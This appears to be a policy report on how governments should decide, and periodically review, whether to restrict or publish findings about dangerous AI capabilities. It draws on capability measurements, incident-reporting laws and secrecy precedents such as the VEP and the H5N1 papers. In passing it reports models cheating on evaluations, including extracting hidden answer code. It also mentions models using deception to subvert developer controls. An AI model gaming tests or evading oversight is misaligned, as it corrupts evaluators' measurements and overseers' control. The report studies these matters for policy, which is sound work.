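| Measure | What an official can learn from it | What an official can't learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | How quickly an old score for software skills is likely to become unremarkable | Whether adversaries hold a particular secret, or how dangerous a biological finding is |
| AISI's cyber time horizon | How quickly findings about individual hacking skills go out of date | Whether a model can combine those skills against a real target |
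| AISI's simulated networks | Whether operators need a new warning | How many real networks are at risk, or whether a security team would stop the attack |

### Uncertainty when officials must decide

The measurements are least precise for the newest models, the ones officials most need to understand. METR warned in May 2026 that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. AISI's cyber set had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest taking 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. If AISI removes its limit on tokens, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. The limit allows AISI to compare models, but it understates what an attacker with more money could do with them.

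Evaluators may also have little time to test a model. A full time-horizon evaluation usually takes METR at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models entirely. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to assess Claude Opus 5.5 before release, and used five tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also note in the title of their account of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

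Cheating also complicates the results. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden strategies, such as extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored this behaviour. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Counting a cheating run as a failure makes sense when measuring ordinary software skill, but it can understate the danger of a cyberattack, because real attackers can also use unintended ways in. If the bug exists only in the test, counting the run as a success can overstate the danger. A government needs the scores from both methods before it decides how sensitive a result is.

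Success in a laboratory test also does not show what a model can do against a defended target. Nobody was defending Zero Energy, and Haigh said the result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But The Jakarta Post reported that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thought the models could probably do more than it had observed.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do in real work. He cites OpenAI data in which agents' horizon on real research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. OpenAI's figures still show fast progress. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (iXBT, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23%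 in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

Naam's objection probably matters less for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. An attacker usually finds out quickly whether an exploit worked, and models have improved fastest on tasks with this kind of quick feedback. Someone developing a biological weapon has to make judgements that may take weeks to check. A government should therefore be slow to conclude from METR's trend that biological information no longer needs to be kept secret.

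The forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks may rank models correctly without showing how much more capable one is than another. A small rise in a score could mean that an attack that always failed now sometimes works, and an official who looks only at the number of points gained might miss that change.

### More secrecy or more openness?

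The argument for more secrecy is that the same document can do more harm as models improve. More people have the skill to use it, a method can become more effective, and a coding agent can turn a partial description into a working tool. As D grows, the other public benefits of publication also count for less in the formula.

Developers make a similar argument about their own research. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models almost twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was helping with the work. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could speed up other developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged the public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. The finding gives the public a stronger reason to ask for the details, even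 though rivals may also have good reason to want them.

Supporters of openness can reply that rising capability makes secrets lose their value sooner, so a government may accept the harms of secrecy for very little protection. Meanwhile, defenders who don't hear about a new capability will keep preparing for the previous one.

The two sides disagree partly about how much of the harm the public can fix. In the earlier example, publication beats restricted sharing only if the public can fix more than 83% of the harm. If a new model raises k from 0.2 to 0.7, that threshold falls to 56%. But if the same model also helps the restricted group fix 60% of the harm instead of 40%, the threshold rises back to 71%. The case for openness therefore depends on whether AI-assisted repair helps hospitals and small firms, or only large companies with good security teams. The slow patching described earlier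 suggests that many hospitals and small firms don't benefit from it yet.

There is also disagreement about whether adversaries can reconstruct what a government withholds. Current agents could reconstruct two of the three tools in ReproBAIT, but it is unclear whether they could reconstruct the most complex one. Secrecy therefore achieves little for a simple method once its general description is public, but its benefits may still outweigh its drawbacks for a complex one.

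On present evidence, governments should quickly publish most of the general cyber results for released models, and restrict methods that work better on stronger models, especially in biology. It is harder to decide whether to share a dangerous result for an unreleased model. Secrecy gives the most protection at that stage because few adversaries can have the model, but an early warning also gives defenders the most time. The government could tell the developer and the most exposed operators everything they need to fix the problem, and warn the public in general terms without identifying the model or method.

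## How governments can track these conditions and set triggers for review

A government that restricts a finding needs to notice when its reasons no longer hold. Besides scheduling reviews, it can name a *trigger*, an event or measured value that starts a review early. For a withheld report on a closed model, an obvious trigger is the release of an open-weight model that can do the same things. But officials will notice this only if someone who knows what the report contains is testing open-weight models.

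### From a measurement to a decision

The system can be as simple as a short record for each restricted document, or for each group of similar ones. When officials restrict a document, they write down the estimates behind the decision, such as a 30% chance that adversaries already have the information. They then take five steps:

1. Choose an indicator for each estimate that could change the decision. For k, testers could measure how often the best open-weight model succeeds at the attack that the document describes.
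2. Name the indicator's source and its owner, the official responsible for reading it.
3. Set how often the owner reads it, and which events call for an extra reading.
4. Fix the value that starts a review, before anyone knows the next reading.
5. Record the outcome of each review and the reasons for it, even when nothing changes.

Officials can't tell how often a trigger gives a false alarm unless they record the reviews that changed nothing. The indicators can be rough, since restricted sharing was the best choice over a wide range of k in the earlier example.

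A trigger should start a review, and the document should stay restricted until the review ends, because an indicator usually covers only part of what a document contains.

The table lists eight possible indicators. The delay is the time between a change in the world and a reading that shows it.

| Condition | Indicator | Source | Updates | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What adversaries know | Months by which open-weight models trail closed ones | AISI, CAISI, Epoch AI | Irregular | Up to about two months | Depends on the choice of tests; an average hides sudden jumps |
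| What adversaries know | Share of a restricted document that staff can rebuild with open-weight models and public sources | The government's own testers | As often as the government pays for it | About a month | Failure says little about a state with better people |
| Current threats | Flaws that attackers already use | CISA, VulnCheck | Continuous | Days to months | Omits attacks that nobody has noticed |
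| Current threats | Incident reports from AI developers | State and EU authorities | As incidents happen | Days for officials, up to a year or so for the public | Legal definitions are narrow |
| Speed of defence | Median time to patch a flaw | Verizon | Yearly | Several months | Omits flaws that organisations never fix |
| Speed of defence | Confirmed flaws still waiting for repair | Gold Eagle | Potentially daily | Days | Outsiders can't check the count |
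| Model capability | Length of task that a model can complete | METR, AISI | After some model releases | Weeks | Least reliable for the strongest models |
| Model capability | Success on simulated networks | AISI | After some model releases | Weeks | Nobody defends most of the networks |

Irregular updates make planning difficult. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (AI Security Institute, 2025) describes the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* as a shared evidence base for policy but gives no date for a second edition, so officials can't rely on the report for quarterly measurements. The institute could easily fix this by announcing dates for updating a few of the measurements, even if the full report comes out less often.

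### The NTIA scheme

The closest official design comes from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. In July 2024, NTIA had to recommend whether the government should restrict open-weight models. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks by collecting evidence, evaluating it, and acting on it.

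The government would collect evidence by supporting research and audits of both open and closed models. It would also keep a list of specific risks, including unlikely ones. Each risk would have a set of possible responses and one or more leading indicators, each with a threshold. Leading indicators, such as the abilities of closed models, change before the danger arrives.

Officials would evaluate the evidence by comparing the indicators with their thresholds and measuring what NTIA calls the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. The government would then consider acting if the added risks of open-weight models substantially outweighed their added benefits. It could restrict access to models or take other measures, such as controlling the materials needed for a weapon.

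An appendix applies the scheme to the risk that AI lets more people make a weapon. The two indicators are how much education a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials are to get. A grid lists possible responses to each combination. If someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon with materials from a supplier under no legal restrictions, officials would consider restricting either a class of models or the materials. If the only suppliers were heavily regulated, the listed response is to do nothing. NTIA meant the grid to show how a decision might work and did not propose using these thresholds.

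A government could use the same structure for a disclosure policy, with responses such as telling more operators or publishing a document. But it would need to respond differently when an open-weight model matches a closed model's ability. For NTIA, this means that it may be too late to keep the ability out of circulation. Under a disclosure policy, officials should then consider publishing more, because hiding the ability no longer achieves much.

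It is unclear whether the government ever carried out the whole scheme. CAISI did in effect measure the runway when it estimated how many months DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 trailed closed models. But no agency appears to have published a list of risks with thresholds and responses, although an internal one may exist. NTIA wrote that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that led to the report, and by September 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments. The scheme is a useful design, but there is no public evidence of whether its thresholds work.

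### What developers must report

Reporting laws can supply information that government tests miss, particularly about models that companies use internally. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench bad policies by acting too early or leave society exposed by waiting. The paper presents California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, as a way to produce the missing evidence. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act imposes a related duty.

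| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures |
| To whom | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
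| By when | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | "Without undue delay" |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline in Article 55 |
| What the public may not see | The reports themselves; a yearly summary omits names and sensitive details | The reports themselves; a yearly summary omits names and sensitive details | Confidential information, which Article 78 protects |

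SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). An incident report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the statute's text on CounselStack. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. California's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, and New York's is due a year later.

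Large developers (in California, those with annual revenue above $500 million) must also send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries may be a better indicator than the incident reports because they can reveal a growing danger before anything goes wrong. Both states require them every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers in California can set the alternative schedule themselves, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires the state's agreement.

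The two states could also receive different amounts of information in future. Each may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of its own. New York would still require a copy of every incident report, but California's law has no such requirement. A developer that followed the federal rule might therefore stop reporting to California, which would then have to ask the federal government for the data.

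The Hugging Face breach was an early test of these laws. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why OpenAI may have had no duty to report it. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It was unclear whether the breach met all of these conditions.

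On 10 August a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. A state that counted only mandatory reports would therefore have had no record of one of the most important AI incidents of 2026. As Arnold and Llerena observe, officials often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or a higher risk until they have the details, which a report should provide.

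They recommend that governments also collect reports of unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and security failures, even if nobody was hurt. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to propose ways to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations of 18 November include broader incident reporting but don't change the law by themselves.

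Information that reaches one authority may not reach the officials who set a disclosure policy. California's law expressly allows the state to pass incident reports to the federal government, but that permission doesn't mention the summaries about internal use. New York's law allows the state to share both. In the EU, the Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with other countries if they have a confidentiality agreement. US or UK officials would therefore need such an agreement before they could use European incident reports as an indicator.

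### A trigger rule with numbers

Suppose a government has told only network operators that a closed model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small company, in six of ten attempts. It then requires testers to run every leading open-weight model ten times on the same network within 30 days of the model's release, with safeguards removed and the same token limit. Three or more successes trigger a review.

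Ten attempts are enough to recognise a clear match. If the new model's true success rate is 60%, it will succeed fewer than three times, and so not trigger a review, in only about 1% of such tests. If its true rate is 30%, the chance of no review rises to 38%. A model with a true rate of 10% will trigger a review 7% of the time.

Kimi K3's single success in ten attempts on a simulated company network would not have started a review under this rule. But one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 44%. Testers could instead make 40 attempts and start a review at eight successes. This would reduce the chance of missing a model with a true rate of 30% to about 6%, and a model with a true rate of 10% would cause a false alarm about 4% of the time. The 30 extra attempts would cost roughly $1,400, based on the estimated $46 for a long run with GLM-5.2.

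The loss from an error depends on what happens after the trigger. In the earlier formula, with other public benefits worth 10 units, publication leads to an expected loss of 40. If k is 0.3, restricted sharing leads to an expected loss of only 22.2, so publishing too early adds 17.8 units of loss. If the new model has raised k to 0.9, restricted sharing leads to an expected loss of 54.6, so missing the change adds 14.6 units. A false alarm that only starts a review takes some staff time, equivalent to a loss of, say, one unit.

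A second indicator can catch changes that the first misses. Suppose each of two independent indicators misses a real change 20% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. Suppose also a 25% chance that the change has already happened when officials take a reading. The table shows the average cost of errors per reading, assuming that a review always reaches the right decision.

| What the rule requires | Missed changes | False alarms | Cost if the trigger starts a review | Cost if the trigger publishes at once |
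|---|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 20% | 10% | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Either of two indicators | 4% | 19% | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Both indicators | 36% | 1% | 1.3 | 1.4 |

A government should therefore start a review when either indicator reaches its threshold. It would need both before publishing automatically, and even then the losses from errors would be more than four times those from starting a review. If each false alarm took 20 units of staff time, requiring both indicators would minimize the losses for reviews too.

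This advantage shrinks if the two indicators tend to be wrong together. Two public benchmarks may both overstate a model's ability because its developer tuned the model to such tests. A network test and evidence of real attacks make a better pair, since a flaw in AISI's simulation wouldn't affect what victims report.

### Delay, gaming and secret evidence

Even a good pair of indicators can be late. An official who waited for Epoch AI's estimate of GLM-5.3's cyber lag would have been about two months behind any criminal who downloaded the model on the day it was released. Officials can address this delay by following NTIA in using closed models as leading indicators, and start preparing a public version of a finding as soon as a closed model gains the relevant ability.

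Developers could give even earlier notice. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone suggest that companies voluntarily report their capability tests and use of computing power, ideally at least a month before training and again a month before deployment. This would help a government estimate when the next jump might come. But they warn that reporting could discourage companies from running tests that might reveal a danger, so they suggest that the government promise to limit how it uses the results, perhaps including protection from liability.

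Much of the other evidence also comes from developers, who can decide which parts of an event an outsider sees. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood also agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. A government could learn a lot from their reports about how the agents behaved, but much less about whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

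Independent verifiers with a legal right of access would reduce governments' dependence on developers' figures. California recently passed one law that sets up a framework for such verifiers and another that creates a registry of AI auditors. The state's November recommendations would go further by requiring independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, as described in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Until verifiers have that access, officials should pair every figure from a developer with one the developer doesn't control.

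Thresholds can also give people a reason to avoid reaching them. A company that must report a risk only when its own assessment finds one can skip the assessment or make it less rigorous. Arnold and Llerena therefore want mandatory minimum requirements for assessments. Private test tasks, which AISI already uses, make it harder for developers to tune a model to the test.

Officials can game a threshold too. An agency that prefers secrecy could set one so high that no model will reach it for years, or skip a measurement when a model seems likely to reach it. To make this harder, the agency could give an independent auditor the threshold and the measurement dates in advance, and explain any later change in writing.

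A threshold chosen in good faith may still become outdated. NTIA gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks even though it was too small to meet a US government definition of a potentially dangerous model. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations could also become outdated if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power. Officials should therefore check the threshold itself at every review.

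If a government announces that a classified indicator hasn't reached its threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the test was sound or whether anyone ran it. Outside scrutiny can be valuable even when outsiders have only some of the facts. After the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena found that experts outside government, working only from public information, had asked many of the questions that investigators needed to answer.

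A government can keep a reading secret and still publish the rule, the date of the reading and a general reason for the secrecy. In New York, a developer that redacts a document the RAISE Act requires it to publish must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026). A government could do the same with its own readings and let an auditor with security clearance examine the originals. It may have to delay announcing that a review has started, because the timing alone could reveal that a newly released model has a dangerous ability.

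## How often existing disclosure and secrecy rules are reviewed

A review that depends on a trigger can be missed because nobody checks the indicator or because officials never thought to track what changed. Many secrecy regimes therefore also schedule reviews in advance. These may cover single decisions, such as whether to keep a software flaw secret for another year, or the rules behind many decisions, such as a guide for classifying documents or a limit on which computers firms can export freely. A government can ​review single decisions diligently while neglecting the rules behind them.

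### Software flaws that agencies keep

Through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), the US government decides whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying, law enforcement or military hacking. The government created the process in secret in 2010 and published the current charter in November 2017. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the main steps:

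1. The agency that finds a flaw sends a description and a recommendation to a secretariat, which the National Security Agency (NSA) runs.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five days to say how disclosure or secrecy would affect their work.
3. If the agencies can't agree, the members of the Equities Review Board vote. They come from agencies that attack networks and agencies that defend them, including the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security.
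4. If the board chooses disclosure, the finder has seven business days to carry it out. If the board chooses secrecy, it reconsiders every year until it decides to disclose or until someone publishes or fixes the flaw.

The board can also tell only selected organisations, or limit how agencies may use a flaw.

The charter groups its criteria under defence, intelligence and operations, commerce, and relations with other countries. The defensive criteria cover much of what k and r measure. They include how likely adversaries are to discover the flaw, how likely the maker is to write a patch, how soon users would install it, and what share of systems would stay unpatched for more than a year. The charter assigns no weights to the criteria. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that no reliable formula exists. She said even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk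 from a flaw because other firms build its code into medical devices and banking machines without its knowledge.

Agencies don't have to submit a flaw to the process if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. They report how many flaws they exclude, but the board doesn't reconsider those flaws each year.

The UK's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published its own Equities Process in November 2018. A panel of technical experts assesses each flaw and an Equity Board decides whether to disclose it, according to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* from IPCO, which oversees the UK agencies' use of surveillance powers. The board's chair usually comes from the National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief executive has the final say in most contested cases. In the United States, the NSA,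 a spy agency, has the central administrative role. SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* suggests that the British arrangement may give more weight to harm at home, but also notes that the centre is part of GCHQ.

GCHQ presumes it will disclose security flaws, and keeps one secret only for a "clear and overriding" national security benefit. Under the criteria Tech Monitor reproduced in 2018, officials consider whether a fix is possible, what intelligence the flaw could provide, how likely someone else is to discover or exploit it, and what damage an attack could do. GCHQ reviews every decision within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence appears, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

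Canada's equivalent agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), has published the clearest review rule of the three. Officials must review a decision to keep a flaw secret at least every twelve months from the original approval. If significant new information emerges about the flaw or ways to reduce its danger, CSE must reassess "at the earliest opportunity". Its criteria include which adversaries could use the flaw against Canadian networks and how much skill they would need. CSE can also postpone a disclosure it has already approved if the maker isn't ready to act on it.

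All three agencies hold reviews yearly, but different events trigger an earlier one. In the American process, the board has one business day to reconsider once the government learns that criminals or foreign states are exploiting a flaw. By then, k is already close to 1. In the Canadian process, a new defence can also trigger a review. An AI testing body could likewise review a restricted finding when a developer announces a better safeguard, without waiting for someone to detect an attack.

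### Whether the yearly reviews happen

Yearly reviews have led to some disclosures. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the US government disclosed 39 flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) in fiscal year 2023. Agencies had submitted 29 of them for the first time. The board had considered the other ten in earlier years and changed its decision on them.

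The appendix doesn't say how many flaws the board kept. Officials have previously claimed to disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. If that was also true of the new submissions in 2023, the board kept at most three of them while releasing ten older ones, so its stock of reviewed flaws shrank. But outsiders can't check the 90% figure, and it leaves out the exempt flaws. The intelligence community also doesn't record how many of the disclosed flaws the makers patched, so the board can't use its past disclosures to improve its estimates of r.

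The process has also failed. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that from 2010 to 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws and it kept the reviews internal. Congress later required figures to be published for every year from 2018, but by early 2025 the intelligence office had released only those for 2023. This reporting duty is the only part of the process set in law, so a president can change or end the yearly review without Congress's approval.

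British oversight also started informally, and gained a legal basis on 8 December 2022, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. After two visits in 2019, IPCO found that GCHQ made careful, evidence-based decisions about individual flaws, but questioned how far it assessed the combined risk of those decisions over time. An agency could have a good reason for keeping each of fifty flaws secret and still leave the country badly exposed, because one theft could release all fifty. A testing body has the same problem if it decides whether to restrict each report separately.

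The best-known disclosure of a software flaw that a government had kept secret followed a theft. The NSA had an exploit called EternalBlue for a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and had used it for more than five years, *The Washington Post* reported in 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers then advertised stolen NSA tools by name. A commentator in Lawfare argues that the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw once it became clear that the group had a copy of the exploit. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, a month before the group published the exploit. In May, criminals used the exploit to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which cost the UK's National Health Service an estimated £92 million. The NSA reacted quickly once the group's copy came to light, but two months wasn't enough for many organisations to install the patch.

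*After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the United States needs to change how it keeps software flaws for offensive use because AI is discovering so many of them. Private organisations have already shortened their own disclosure deadlines. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, used to give makers 90 days to write a patch and 30 more to distribute it. According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, the team now publishes after 90 days in total, and will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Anthropic has cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

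Both organisations gave the same reason, which was that AI had made it unsafe to keep assuming nobody else was likely to find a flaw in the meantime. The American, British and Canadian yearly intervals all predate this change. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that shorter deadlines would make software maintainers "burn out and give up". But a government can review a secret more often without leaving less time for repairs, because a review doesn't have to end in publication.

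### Classified documents

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets the general US rules for classifying information. An official who classifies something must choose a date or event that will end the classification. If the official can't identify an earlier date or event, the limit is normally ten years, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. The order states that "no information may remain classified indefinitely", though it allows longer periods for the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

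Under the order, historically valuable records also become declassified automatically at the end of the year in which they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them, unless an exemption applies. If officials do nothing, these records should therefore be released, whereas information in the equities processes stays secret.

Old records have often stayed closed despite automatic declassification. Several agencies may want to check the same document, and a 1998 law requires most old records to be searched for nuclear weapons information before release. The automatic declassification rule also set a date without providing enough staff to meet it. When Obama signed the order, the National Archives had a backlog of more than 400 million pages that had already been subject to automatic declassification. He gave officials until the end of 2013 to deal with it.

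Classification guides are a better model for a disclosure policy, since thousands of employees use them to decide which facts about a programme to classify. Agencies must review each guide at least every five years. The order also requires a periodic *fundamental classification guidance review*, in which an agency checks all its guides against current circumstances and looks for secrets that no longer need protection. The first was due by June 2012, and the implementing rules require another at least every five years. Agencies must send the results to the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification, and publish an unclassified version.

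In the first round, the Defense Department reported retiring about a fifth of the guides it reviewed. Across the government, the number of new decisions to classify information fell from about 127,000 in fiscal 2011 to 73,000 in 2012 and 59,000 in 2013. The review probably contributed, but agencies count these decisions inconsistently and other policies changed in the same years. Employees applied existing guides about 80 million times in 2013, so correcting one guide can matter much more than correcting one document.

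The ten-year default would be too long for many AI test results. Open-weight models catch up at hacking so quickly that a classified score could stay secret for more than nine years after anyone could reproduce it. Officials can avoid this without changing the order, because it lets them tie declassification to an event instead of a date. For example, they could declassify a score once an open-weight model achieves it.

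### The H5N1 papers

Secrecy about research can change much faster than classification does. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study human flu. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

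On 20 December 2011 the US government announced that its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Officials would find a way to give those details to people who needed them. The advice had no legal force, but the journals delayed publication.

The board reversed its position on 30 March 2012, 101 days after the announcement, following two days of meetings. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

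Several pieces of evidence had changed the board's estimates:

- **The danger looked smaller.** The revised papers made clear that ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died, contrary to what many people had understood. Kawaoka's virus combined parts of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic flu, and was not lethal to ferrets either.
- **Defenders could use the details.** Some of the relevant mutations already existed in wild viruses, so surveillance laboratories could look for them.
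- **Restricted sharing had proved impractical.** A World Health Organization meeting in February concluded that nobody could quickly set up a system for deciding who would receive the details. Board members also heard about legal obstacles, including export controls and freedom-of-information law.

In the earlier formula, the first point lowered D, the second raised r_public, and the third brought r_limited close to zero, leaving a choice between publication and secrecy. The virus hadn't changed in those 101 days, and there was no sign that adversaries had learned anything. Much of the reversal came from a better understanding of facts that the two teams already had. A government should therefore allow an early review of a rushed decision, even when no outside condition has changed.

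Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full, complained that the organisers had chosen an agenda and speakers that favoured publication. The six dissenting votes suggest that the evidence was far from conclusive. In March the government also issued a policy requiring agencies to look for dangerous experiments in the research they fund. The policy covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven types of experiment, and it moved the main decision to before anyone had written a paper that a journal would have to censor.

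### Export limits for fast computers

The US government restricted exports of fast computers because weapons designers and codebreakers could use them. It measured speed in *MTOPS*, millions of theoretical operations per second, and required an export licence for computers above a set limit. From 1995 the strictest limits short of an embargo applied to a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The government then raised these limits five times in less than three years.

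| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months on average. But it stayed at 7,000 for almost four years, and most of the increase came in the 30 months after July 1999, when the Clinton administration promised to review the limits every six months. The administration announced the next three increases at intervals of seven, six and five months.

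The 1995 decision drew on a Stanford study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. They argued that a limit makes sense only if it is above the speed of machines too common to control and below the speed needed for the military uses the government wants to prevent. They estimated that US computer technology of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS was already uncontrollable and that 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. The same test works for AI safety information, with freely available models as the lower bound.

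In 1998, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office concluded that the study lacked the evidence to show that such machines were uncontrollable. They also found that foreign rivals offered few comparable machines, and criticised the government for not assessing how countries of concern might use the computers. Foreign competition therefore only partly explains why the limits were raised. Much of the pressure came from American firms' mass-market processors, which buyers could get almost anywhere and combine into faster machines.

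In 1996, after the government loosened the rule, the company Silicon Graphics sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. Congress responded in 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the government before selling machines above 2,000 MTOPS to the restricted countries. It also imposed a 180-day wait before the president could raise that level. If computer speeds double every 18 months, a typical machine is about a quarter faster by the end of the wait, so the new level was partly out of date when it took effect. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

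Frequent reviews didn't fix a poor measure. By 2000 buyers could link many ordinary computers into a cluster that exceeded the limit, and the auditors called the control system ineffective. In 2002 they also found the government's justification for the latest increase in the limit incomplete. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a measure better suited to modern machines. The computing threshold in SB 53 could go out of date in the same way.

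### Review clauses in AI law

The review clauses in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mainly concern which systems and companies the laws cover. Article 112 of the EU Act requires the European Commission to assess the lists of high-risk AI uses and prohibited practices once a year. This duty continues until the Commission's delegated powers under the Act expire, originally after five years.

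The 2024 text also requires larger evaluations. By August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on whether to add areas of high-risk use, extend the duties to inform people that they are dealing with AI, or strengthen supervision. It must also review the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The 2026 amendments postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, so the Commission would have little experience of those duties to draw on for its first report.

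None of the yearly work covers what the AI Office should publish from the confidential material that companies give it. The general review, held every four years, covers the entire Act, so it could include Article 78, the confidentiality rule. But the Commission has no specific duty to ask whether its decisions about secrecy still make sense, and several generations of models could be released between general reviews.

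Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must assess each year whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still fit the technology. Its first recommendations to the legislature are due by 1 January 2027. They could lead to a change in the law's computing threshold, and so in which companies must report incidents. However, the department is not required to review the exemption that keeps those reports out of public records.

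SB 53 also requires large developers to review their published safety frameworks at least once a year and, if they make a material change, to publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A government could easily apply the same rule to its own disclosure policy. It would then have to explain publicly any decision to publish less, even if it kept the underlying findings secret.

### Intervals, deciders and defaults compared

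The table compares these regimes. Inaction leaves the existing rule or secret in place in most of them.

| Regime | Subject of review | Interval | Who decides | Main criteria | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
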